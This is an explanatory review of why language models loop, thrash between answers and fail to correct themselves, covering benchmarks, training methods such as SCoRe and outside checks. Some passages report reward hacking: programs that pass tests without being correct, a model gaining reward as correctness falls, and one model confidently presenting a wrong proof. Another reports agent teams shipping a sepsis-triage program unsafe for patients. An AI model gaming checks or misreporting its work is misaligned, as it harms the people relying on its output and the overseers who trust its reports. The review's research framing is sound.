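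Suppose a model is repeating a sentence of 30 tokens and gives each token a probability of 99%. With plain sampling, it has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of repeating the sentence once more and a 5% chance of repeating it ten more times. With top-*p* sampling at 90%, it is certain to keep repeating the sentence as long as the probabilities stay that high. In Chen and Wang's tests on 11 open models, between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages had become inescapable in this way, compared with none under plain sampling.

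By default, llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, uses top-*p* to remove unlikely tokens before it applies temperature, so a higher temperature cannot get a model out of such a loop. A higher temperature can still help earlier, by making the model less likely to repeat itself enough times to get stuck.

Repetition penalties can break a loop more directly, but they also discourage repetition that the text needs. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), a penalty of 1.2 removed the loops but made 73% of the outputs incoherent. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), a gentler kind of penalty cut the loop rate on very long texts from at least 95% to between 27% and 38%, but the writing was no better. As with temperature, reducing the repetition did not make the model more capable of the task.

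### Loop rates in models released in 2026

Newer models still loop on some prompts. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested four Gemma 4 models on eight requests for factual lists, such as the episodes of a television series. At a temperature of 0.7, they detected loops in 51 of 512 responses, or 10%. The worst case was the smallest model with reasoning switched off, which looped in seven of eight attempts to list the 88 constellations. In one of those seven, the first 47 entries were mostly right, but every entry from 48 to 88 was "Volans".

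These rates come from prompts the researchers knew were troublesome. In a later test, reworded versions of four of them produced loops in 46 of 256 responses (18%), while requests for the US states and the chemical elements produced none in 128. The rate also depends on the detector. On 400 prompts, one detector flagged loops in 45% of the responses from Qwen3.5-4B and another flagged them in 18.5%.

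Training can make loops much rarer. In Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, a small reasoning model looped 15.7% of the time on prompts chosen by its developer after the middle stage of training, and 15.0% after fine-tuning on example replies. Training on pairs of better and worse replies, with looping replies as the worse ones, reduced the rate to 4.3%, and reinforcement learning with a penalty for repetition reduced it to 0.4%. In Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, an early version of a larger model looped on 10.2% of hard mathematics and coding prompts, and on 1.4% after training aimed at the token that begins each loop.

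All of these models are open, and most are small. The commercial models tested in LoopBench are well behind those of late 2026. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 5.3% of the LoopBench questions and Claude Opus 4.1 on 4.7%, and nearly all of these loops were numerical. Neither looped on any of the AIME or general science questions in the same study.

A model can also be stuck even if it rarely repeats itself exactly. Lazaridis and colleagues changed a small number of internal components in each Gemma 4 model, which reduced detected loops from 46 to 12 in 384 responses to new prompts and rewordings. But when the two larger models were allowed more tokens, they often corrected themselves endlessly instead. In one response, the 31-billion-parameter model used thousands of tokens on the title of a single episode and wrote "I am looping", but never settled on an answer. Lazaridis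 and colleagues suggest that the model could not recall the title precisely. If so, suppressing the repetition could not have helped it finish, because it still would not have been able to recall the title.

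## Whether paradoxes and contradictions trap a model

Reasoning models often loop when they cannot find the next useful step. The evidence suggests that this can happen without a paradox, although a badly posed question can make a model reason for much longer than a well-posed one.

### The liar sentence

The best-known paradox is the liar sentence, "This sentence is false." If the sentence is true, then it is false, because that is what it says. If it is false, then what it says is correct, so it is true.

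Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A simple program could start with a guess $v_0$, work out which truth value follows from it, and repeat this until the value stops changing:

$$v_{n+1} = 1 - v_n$$

Starting from 1, the value alternates between 1 and 0. The program halts only if *v* = 1 − *v*, which requires *v* to be ½. Since ½ is neither true nor false, the program runs forever.

The first program fails to halt because of its stopping rule as much as because of the sentence. A second program could test each value once, find that neither is consistent, print "no consistent value", and halt.

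A language model follows neither program. Its reply ends when it generates a special end token, which it can do without first finding a consistent truth value. It can write that the sentence is a paradox and stop. If it never generates the end token, the token limit ends the run. A paradox therefore cannot keep a model running forever, but a model that reaches the limit while working on one uses a lot of computing and gives no answer.

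### The paradox tasks in LoopBench

LoopBench has 100 questions in a category called "logical paradox", but Duan and colleagues report loop rates only for all 700 questions together, so their results don't show whether paradoxes make loops more likely. The paradox questions are also very different from the liar sentence, because they are puzzles about perfectly rational people who must deduce hidden numbers from what they can see and what the others announce.

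Both published examples contradict themselves, apparently by accident. In the first, 16 logicians stand in a four-by-four grid. Each has a number and can see the other numbers in their row and column. The host announces that every row adds to 50. Any logician could immediately work out their own number by subtracting the other three in their row from 50, yet in the puzzle nobody knows theirs for 35 rounds.

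The second example puts 16 numbers on the corners of a four-dimensional cube. Each pair of opposite corners must add up to 34, and there are eight pairs, so the total must be 272. But the eight numbers on each cubic face must add up to 68. Two opposite faces contain all 16 corners, so the total must also be 136. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, an open model, got stuck and kept quoting the condition about opposite corners.

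The overall rates limit how much of the looping paradoxes can explain. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B repeated sentences in about 314 of its 700 responses. Even if it had looped on all 100 paradox questions, at least 214 of its loops would have come from other tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning switched on, each had only about two such loops in 700 responses. Each must therefore have responded to at least 98 of the 100 paradox questions without looping, whether or not it identified any contradictions.

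Individual transcripts show more clearly what goes wrong. Duan and colleagues chose them to illustrate loops, so they can't be used to estimate how often loops occur, but they include three quite different kinds of question.

One question asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B to solve the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three rods and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. It also required the two smallest disks to move exactly once each. This is impossible, because those two disks would end up on different rods and leave the third disk nowhere to go. The model worked out that a three-disk version was impossible and wrote that the full problem might be too. It then objected that the question asked for a solution, looked for another interpretation, and repeated the same passage.

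Another transcript shows a loop without a contradiction. The puzzle lists statements by 12 people, and the task is to work out who is lying. It has two consistent answers, one with five truth-tellers and one with four. Qwen3-32B found both, but reasoned that such a puzzle should have only one answer, so it must have made a mistake. It searched for the mistake, found the same two answers and started again.

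The third question had a single, fairly easy answer. MiMo-V2-Flash had to find the shortest path between two points in a three-dimensional grid with obstacles. The points are seven steps apart along each axis, so no path can be shorter than 21 steps, and a path that goes straight up before going across meets no obstacles. The model wrote that the direct path was 21 steps, then got stuck recounting the steps of a different route.

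In two of these cases, the model found the right conclusion but rejected it because the question seemed to imply a different one. The benchmark's instructions may have made this more likely. They require the model to be meticulous, show every step and put a final answer in a box, but they don't mention that a question might have no answer, or more than one.

### Questions with a missing premise

A question can also be unanswerable because it leaves something out. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, took questions that had exactly one answer and removed a fact needed to reach it. If *P* is the full set of premises, *P*′ the set with one removed, and *F*(*P*, *Q*) the set of answers to question *Q* that follow from *P*, their definition is

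$$|F(P, Q)| = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad |F(P', Q)| \neq 1$$

Suppose James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, for a weekly total of 540 metres. If the problem omits the sprint length, the remaining facts don't contradict each other, but they no longer determine the total.

The researchers made 582 such pairs from GSM8K problems and checked by hand that the altered questions could not be solved. The table shows the average response length for each version and how often the models identified the missing fact and either declined to answer or asked for it. GPT-4o judged the responses.

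| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, premise missing | Ratio | Declined or asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 1.0 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 0.9 | 44.0% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 2.4 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 3.9 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 2.6 | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 519 | 2,302 | 4.4 | 24.6% |

The first two models have no reasoning mode, and their responses were slightly shorter when a premise was missing. The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much, but most of them were still less likely to point out the problem. The exception was o1, which pointed it out more often than any other model in the table.

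Because each altered question is paired with a complete version, the extra length must come from the missing premise and not from the topic or the wording. This is some of the best evidence that a flawed question can prolong reasoning. But longer reasoning doesn't necessarily mean that a model is stuck in a loop. Fan and colleagues measured how similar the steps in one model's responses were to each other, and the average rose only from 0.45 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. The model was repeating much of the same content in different words, and it usually reached an answer.

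The models also tended to notice the flaw early. Fan and colleagues split each chain of thought into paragraphs and looked for the first one that questioned whether the problem could be solved. DeepSeek-R1 expressed this doubt in 95.5% of its responses, on average around the second paragraph. It declined to answer or asked for the missing fact in only 16.5%, so in at least 79% of responses it raised the doubt and answered anyway.

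This fits the view that models often fail to use what they know, but it is not conclusive. The published rates of doubt cover only questions with a missing premise, so a model that doubted every question in the same way would score just as well, and reasoning models often write "wait" and "maybe". However, DeepSeek-R1 used words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" 45 times per response when a premise was missing and only about four times when the question was complete, so something in its reasoning clearly responded to the missing premise.

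Training may explain why the doubt had so little effect. Fan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning rewards right answers without limiting length enough, which encourages a model to keep trying. They also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables. It then wrote much longer responses to the school problems and declined less often. Its responses to complete questions also became longer, so copying a wordier style may explain part of the change.

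A model can quickly reject a question that makes no sense if the fault is obvious enough. In another test, the researchers swapped the final questions of 300 simple word problems, so that a story about cookies might end by asking how many pencils someone has. DeepSeek-R1 declined 84.3% of these and o1 declined 99.0%, using an average of 581 tokens.

All of these models date from early 2025 or before, but some newer ones have a related problem. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi notes that when the model was set to think harder, it often gave a wrong answer where it would otherwise have said "I don't know".

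### The seahorse emoji

There is no seahorse emoji, though many people believe there is. In September 2025, a user on X posted an exchange in which ChatGPT failed to recognise that the emoji doesn't exist, and the *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025) followed, testing other models on the same question. Futurism's *In Its Confusion* describes ChatGPT's reply as stammering and takes it as a sign that the model will make up facts to give a satisfying answer.

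The cause seems to be a false belief that a seahorse emoji exists, combined with a limit on what the model can write. *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes the programmer Theia Vogel, who suggests that models may have learned the belief from people in the training data, or generalised from the many other sea animals that do have an emoji. There was also a proposal for a seahorse emoji, which failed in 2018.

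*Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation of why models keep producing the wrong emoji. To write a token, a model builds an internal signal, and its last layer picks the token that best matches it. When asked for a seahorse emoji, the model builds a signal that combines "seahorse" and "emoji". No token corresponds to that combination, so the last layer picks a near match, perhaps a fish or a horse. Once that emoji is in the text, the model can recognise it as wrong, apologise and try again, but the next attempt fails for the same reason.

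The model is stuck because it keeps attempting something it cannot do. This can look like a paradox, but the question has a simple and consistent answer, which is no. The model can get out by giving up the belief.

### Answer thrashing

A model can also fail to write the correct answer to a question that has one, even after working it out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 calls this "answer thrashing", where the model switches back and forth between two candidate answers. Anthropic saw it in some cases during training.

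In the published example, the model had to find the area of a triangle. It reached the equation −½*S* = −12, which gives *S* = 24, but wrote 48. It identified the error, worked out 24 again, and again wrote 48. It wrote that it kept giving 48 by accident, switched to capital letters, and at one point blamed a demon. The final reply derived 24 correctly and then gave 48 in the answer box.

The model had learned the wrong number in training because the problem's answer key was incorrect, so reinforcement learning gave a higher reward for 48. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with this kind of mistake.

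Two tools for examining a model's internals supported the explanation. An attribution graph, which traces an output back to the internal features that contributed to it, linked the written "48" to a feature that promotes the output 48. This feature was already active while the model was reading the problem, before it had calculated anything. An activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, was applied to a token in the problem and described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

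Two influences on the next token conflict. The calculation in the text favours 24, which is correct, but an association from training favours 48, so the model has trouble writing 24. This is not a logical paradox like the liar sentence, where both possible answers fail, because the equation has exactly one solution and accepting it leads to no contradiction.

Suppose each attempt has a 90% chance of producing 48, whatever came before. The model would need ten attempts on average to write 24, and in about 35% of cases it would need more than ten. But it would eventually write 24, whereas the program looking for the liar sentence's truth value could never find one. Real episodes may last longer, because each 48 in the text could make the next one more likely.

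Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the company gave only to selected partners, reports that in most episodes the model recovered and gave the correct output. Occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer, such as an empty list.

Thrashing was also very rare. Anthropic estimates that it occurred in roughly 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. This implies a rate of about 0.03% for Opus 4.6, whose system card gives no figure. That card reports that a feature linked to panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5% of training episodes, but this is not the rate of thrashing, because the feature also appeared in long chains of thought with no sign of distress. Anthropic saw no thrashing in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and expected it to be rare outside training.

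The later system card also corrects the earlier explanation. Thrashing in Mythos Preview sometimes involved variable names in code, where a faulty answer key was not the cause. Anthropic now thinks that any memorised sequence can cause thrashing. Across 40 examples, internal representations of stubbornness and outrage rose when the model first wrote the wrong thing, stayed high while it struggled, and fell when it recovered. Whatever these representations are, they may therefore be a warning sign.

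### Contradiction or any impasse

The evidence so far fits two explanations. Contradiction itself may cause loops, because each line of reasoning undoes the last. Alternatively, any impasse, including a contradiction, may cause a loop if the model does not stop.

The strongest support for the second reading comes from models that got stuck on tasks that involved no contradiction. In one of Anthropic's transcripts, Mythos Preview had a simple question to answer, but the tool it needed for running commands returned no output. It made 847 attempts, including writing its output into file names, before apologising for being unable to answer. In another, the model was asked to prove an inequality that could not be proved. It quickly noticed that the problem was underspecified, but then tried one trivial special case 56 times and finally presented an incorrect proof confidently.

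Models can repeat themselves even on a routine task that contains no paradox. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026) had models correct the errors of Tesseract, a program that reads text from images. Two open Qwen models fell into loops in 3.37% and 1.42% of their outputs, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 5 never did on the same images. An output counted as a loop if any phrase of two to four words appeared three times, which is a much looser criterion than those used for reasoning loops.

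Opus 4.6 also tried one substitution after another on an integral and kept arriving at *I* = *I*, which is true whatever the value of *I*. The equation resembles the sentence "This sentence is true", which is consistent whether it is true or false. Like the puzzle with two answers, it leaves the answer open rather than creating a contradiction.

Models can therefore loop without a contradiction. A contradiction also doesn't seem to be enough to cause a loop, since the strongest models in LoopBench hardly ever repeated sentences, even though at least some of the questions contradicted themselves. Contradictions could still make loops more likely than other impasses do, but none of these studies can show that, because their contradictory questions also differ from the others in length, subject and difficulty.

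A fair test would compare paradoxes with almost identical puzzles that can be solved. Statements about liars suit this well. Suppose A, B and C each either tell the truth or lie. A says that B is lying, and B says that C is lying. Changing only what C says gives three kinds of puzzle.

| C's statement | Consistent answers |
|---|---|
| "A is lying" | None |
| "A and B are both telling the truth" | One: only B tells the truth |
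| "A is telling the truth" | Two: A and C tell the truth, or only B does |

The first version is a liar paradox spread over three people. If A tells the truth, B is lying, so C tells the truth, which means A is lying. If A is lying, B tells the truth, so C is lying, which means A tells the truth.

These examples are too easy for a current model, but the same method works with 12 people or more. The prompt should require every consistent answer. Otherwise, a paradox would take more work than a solvable puzzle, because a model could stop at the puzzle's first solution but would have to rule out every possibility in the paradox. Each model would answer all three versions with the same temperature and token limit.

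If contradiction causes loops, the paradoxes should produce more of them than either of the other versions. If the model loops because it keeps searching until it finds exactly one answer, the puzzles with two answers should cause about as many loops as the paradoxes, and telling the model that a puzzle may have no answer or several should reduce the loops in both. If difficulty alone causes loops, all three versions should produce them at similar rates.

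The test would need about 435 independent responses to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between loop rates of 5% and 10% at the usual 5% significance level. LoopBench has only 100 paradox questions, so even results broken down by task could easily miss a difference of that size.

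## Whether training and outside checks fix the failures

If a model can correct itself but rarely does, training should make it do so more often. If it can't, only information from outside should help. The two cases are hard to tell apart in practice, because training with an answer key also gives the model new information.

### Why copying corrections fails

The obvious way to teach a model self-correction is to show it examples. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* before developing their own method, SCoRe. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, attempt competition mathematics problems twice, and asked it to correct any error before the second attempt.

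Two methods were used to turn these attempts into training examples. STaR keeps only the cases where a wrong first answer became right. Pair-SFT joins a wrong answer to a right one for the same problem, as if the second corrected the first. The table gives the share of all problems where each trained model changed a wrong answer to a right one on its second attempt, and the share where it changed a right answer to a wrong one.

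| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Every STaR example starts with a wrong answer, so the examples didn't teach the model when to keep its answer. Adding examples in which a right answer stays the same removed most of the damage, but it made the Pair-SFT model change its answers so rarely that it never corrected a mistake. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", in which the model learns to give its best first answer and then make only trivial changes.

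The examples also go out of date, because they contain the original model's mistakes and training changes which mistakes the model makes. During Pair-SFT training, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of old first attempts but worse at correcting its own new ones.

Imitation still helped in Tsui's work, where fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on long chains of thought made it correct far more planted errors. But planted errors are also a fixed set, and Kumar's results suggest that success on a fixed set may not carry over to a model's own mistakes.

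### Rewarding improvement between attempts

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning instead of examples. The model writes both attempts itself, so it always practises on its current mistakes, and a program checks each answer against the known correct one. Reinforcement learning alone does not prevent collapse, because a model can earn the full reward on the training problems by getting the first answer right and repeating it.

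The first stage of SCoRe therefore rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model if its first attempts drift away from those of the original model. With the first attempts held at their old quality, the model can raise its reward only by revising them well. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress:

$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. The formula leaves out a small penalty for diverging from the starting model. With α = 2, the rewards are as follows.

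| First attempt | Second attempt | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |

With the bonus added up this way, a mistake that the model repairs gets a higher reward than two right answers, which could train a model to give a wrong first answer so that it can correct it. This did not appear to happen, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with and without the bonus.

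In mathematics tests by Kumar and colleagues, a second attempt lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points but raised the trained model's by 4.4. They report the 15.6-point difference as the gain in self-correction. But on these problems the model mostly learned when to keep an answer, since 14.4 of those points come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers.

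On code, by contrast, most of the improvement came from fixing wrong answers rather than spoiling fewer right ones. Kumar and colleagues used SCoRe to train Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming problems and tested it on another, HumanEval. On its second attempt, the original model fixed 7.9% of the problems and spoiled 4.9%. After SCoRe, it fixed 15.2% and spoiled 3.0%. The model had no access to test results when it revised.

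The practical benefit is smaller than the headline figure. Two attempts with SCoRe reached 64.4% on the mathematics problems, 2.6 points more than ordinary reinforcement learning reached with a single attempt. Removing the first stage or the bonus roughly halved the gain between attempts, though on 500 problems these differences come to only nine to 11 answers. Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of revision, so it is unclear whether a third attempt would help.

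### What reasoning models have learned since

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is now a standard part of training reasoning models. It strengthens any line of reasoning that ends in a right answer (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). This may teach a model to correct itself, or only to reach the right answer sooner. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews the work since SCoRe and concludes that feedback on outcomes is what makes self-correction usable. Studies of what models write after reaching an answer are less encouraging.

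*First Try Matters* examined 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models. In over 90% of cases, the reasoning between one candidate answer and the next left the answer unchanged, and usually in fewer than 2% it turned a wrong answer into a right one. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), checks after the answer corrected only five of DeepSeek-R1's failed answers, all of which had only formatting errors.

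*First Try Matters* also tested what such text contributes to training. The researchers cut chains of thought after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then fine-tuned two small models on equal amounts of each. Models trained on the longest chains were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain and later reflection for 0.3. However, before they were cut, the chains all repeated the right answer more than six times, so the models had few corrections to learn from.

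Changes of approach before the first answer could matter more. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that Qwen2.5 and Llama models rarely changed their approach partway through a chain of thought, and that accuracy was usually lower when they did. Models may change approach mainly when a problem is going badly, which would produce the same correlation even if the change helped. But when the researchers triggered a reconsideration at points of high uncertainty, accuracy on a mathematics test rose by 8.41 points. Like the word "Wait", the trigger held no information about the answer, so these models had some ability to reconsider that they did not reliably use at the right time.

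*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* reports a similar effect in 62 cases where DeepSeek-R1 or another reasoning model, QwQ, had failed to correct a wrong answer. Asking the model for the cause of the error, for alternatives and for a new strategy could lead it to correct some of them. Because all 62 answers started out wrong, it is unknown how often these prompts would turn right answers wrong, as it is for "Wait".

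The best evidence that models have unused ability comes from training without an answer key. One method samples many answers to a question and rewards those that agree with the majority. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), this raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model's majority answers on a mathematics test from 66.4% to 85.2%. The training used no outside information about the answers, so the model must already have had most of the ability it needed.

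Training on majority-vote labels can work even when the majority is often wrong. Suppose three of ten answers agree on a wrong number, and the other seven are all different and also wrong. The shared number becomes the label, but the seven answers that don't match it still correctly get no reward. In one run described in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), only 37% of the early majority labels were right, yet 92% of the rewards were correct.

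The improvement does not last. *Checking the Checkers* reports that at the scale of a full training set, every reward of this kind in one comparison eventually collapsed, by roughly 1,000 training steps even in the most stable settings. In another case, the model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its reward went up. Agreement among the model's answers is a good guide until the model learns to give the same wrong answers consistently, after which nothing in the training can distinguish them from correct ones.

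### What an outside check adds

A test, a calculator or a proof checker produces its result without using the model's parameters. Even if a model keeps approving a step in which 192 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1, a calculator will give the correct remainder, 3.

How much a check helps depends on how often right and wrong answers pass it. If a share *a* of answers are right, *s* is the share of right answers that pass and *e* the share of wrong ones that pass, then

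$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{a s}{a s + (1-a) e}$$

The self-check measured in *S²R* accepted 87% of right answers and caught 67% of wrong ones. At those rates, if 800 of 1,000 answers were right, it would reject 134 wrong answers and 104 right ones. A model that revised everything it rejected would risk spoiling almost as many right answers as it had wrong ones to fix. Suppose a set of software tests passed every right program and 10% of wrong ones. If 800 of 1,000 programs were right, the tests would reject 180 wrong programs and no right ones, and 97.6% of the programs that passed would be right.

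A model told that its answer is wrong may still be unable to fix it. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which even strong 2023 models could not repair their programs when given test cases without the desired outcomes. A check also helps little if the model repeats the same mistake in every new attempt.

Proof checkers come closest to an ideal check. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, a small core program accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic and what is already proved, so a persuasive but wrong argument fails. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted the announcement of a Lean proof made with Claude but left discussion of it for the following week.

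A model can succeed this way even if it can't reliably judge its own proofs. If each attempt at a step had a 1% chance of being valid, 300 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of including at least one valid proof, and the checker would find it. Without the checker, someone would have to find about three valid proofs among 300 that might all sound convincing.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they mean. In Lean, for instance, subtracting one natural number from another never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A theorem about "the difference between two numbers" can therefore be correct in Lean but mean something its author did not intend. For a famous conjecture, checking the statement means reading a few lines, whereas the proof may run to many thousands.

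### When wrong answers pass

Most software has a set of tests but no complete specification. Suppose a model has to write a function that identifies leap years, and the tests check that it returns "no" for 2023 and "yes" for 2000 and 2024. The program `year % 4 == 0`, which accepts any year divisible by four, passes all three tests. It is wrong for 1900 and 2100, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The program `year in (2000, 2024)` also passes, although it only checks whether the year is one of the two leap years in the tests.

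When a wrong program passes these tests, the model may report success with more confidence than before. This problem is worse on hard tasks, where a larger share of the passing programs are wrong. If the tests pass every correct program and 10% of wrong ones, a model that is right 80% of the time will be right in 97.6% of the programs that pass. If the model is right only 1% of the time, 10 correct programs and 99 wrong ones pass out of every 1,000, so only 9% of the passing programs are correct. In that case, a model that retries until a program passes will usually stop at a wrong one.

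Training can make this weakness worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls solutions that pass without being correct the "only failure mode" of rewards from automatic checks, but that failure can become dominant. All three leap-year programs, including the right one, would earn the same reward, and the memorised one may be the easiest to find. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model trained against an imperfect checker earned more reward as its correctness fell. Auditing some of the responses and using those verdicts to adjust the training reversed the trend. Developers can therefore use a flawed check if they sometimes compare it with a better one.

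### Other models as critics

Where no test exists, another model could check the answers. It might have information that the first model lacks, but models often make the same mistakes. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a further problem that arises when one model both writes and grades answers during training. Because the two roles share parameters, an update can raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the grader more lenient. The method keeps the grader accurate by adding labelled examples, which supply outside information.

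Critics can also fail for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that teams of agents behaved less ethically than single agents running on the same models. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause and tested remedies on five Claude models.

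In their main task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program's safety score was the share of sepsis cases it caught. It had to catch at least 95% of them and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, and no program could meet both goals.

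A team had one manager and eight coders, each responsible for one part of the program. With Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the share of cases the team's program caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the share a single agent's program caught. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, coders reviewing one another and the manager reviewing everyone, then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with the two strongest models. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better but unevenly. Combining a safety lead with a written statement of the system's safety requirements worked most reliably.

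The single agent and the team members ran on the same model, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap. Another Claude model read the transcripts and noted whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to four after adjusting statistically for those three behaviours. The adjustment can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, but the explanation is plausible, because an agent that checks only one part may never run the whole program on patient data and get outside evidence of how it performs.

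The pattern was less clear in a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at three points, and the three behaviours consistently explained the gap only for Opus 4.7. Both tasks measured how agents traded safety against cost or readership, not whether they could find a factual error, so a reviewer might still be good at catching a wrong sum.

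### Work without a clear answer

Some work can't be checked with a test or an answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examines whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

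Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the rest were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Even the 60% could be luck, because if 19 models, the number in the main comparison, guessed at random on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average. But Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time, which makes pure luck less likely.

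Baig and colleagues found two sources of error. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question improved accuracy by 17 points, but the test covered only 18 pairs.

Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026. Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reports that two scored near chance and one below it. A score well below chance would mean that a model tended to prefer the opposite of what the researchers preferred, rather than having no preference.

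That might not make the model wrong, since the standard is uncertain. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal. The commenter also objected that the models had used few tokens and could not search the web.

Models do much better at research when they get results back from their experiments. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model designs experiments, a separate coding agent runs them and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best human experts with less than half the computing, although the uncertainty range for its advantage was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner,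 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce ten faults in other models, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

The agents in Chen's study could try a poor idea, see its score and drop it, while a model on TASTE has to choose before anyone has run either experiment. The tasks also require different skills, since one involves designing an experiment and the other ranking two written plans.

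## What the failures mean for long tasks and for people who rely on the answers

An agent that gets a score after every experiment can drop a poor idea early. But much of the work people now give agents takes hundreds of steps, few of which are scored. Some people expect the failures to matter less in this kind of work as models improve. Others argue that rarer errors can still do more harm, because models work for longer and people check them less.

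### Evidence that the failures are fading

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model succeeds at in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the horizon of o3, a leading model of 2025, at around 110 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

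That is about 15 times as long, although METR also changed the tasks. The earlier study attributed the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. The agents in these tests can run code and see the results, so the gains do not show that models have become better at intrinsic self-correction.

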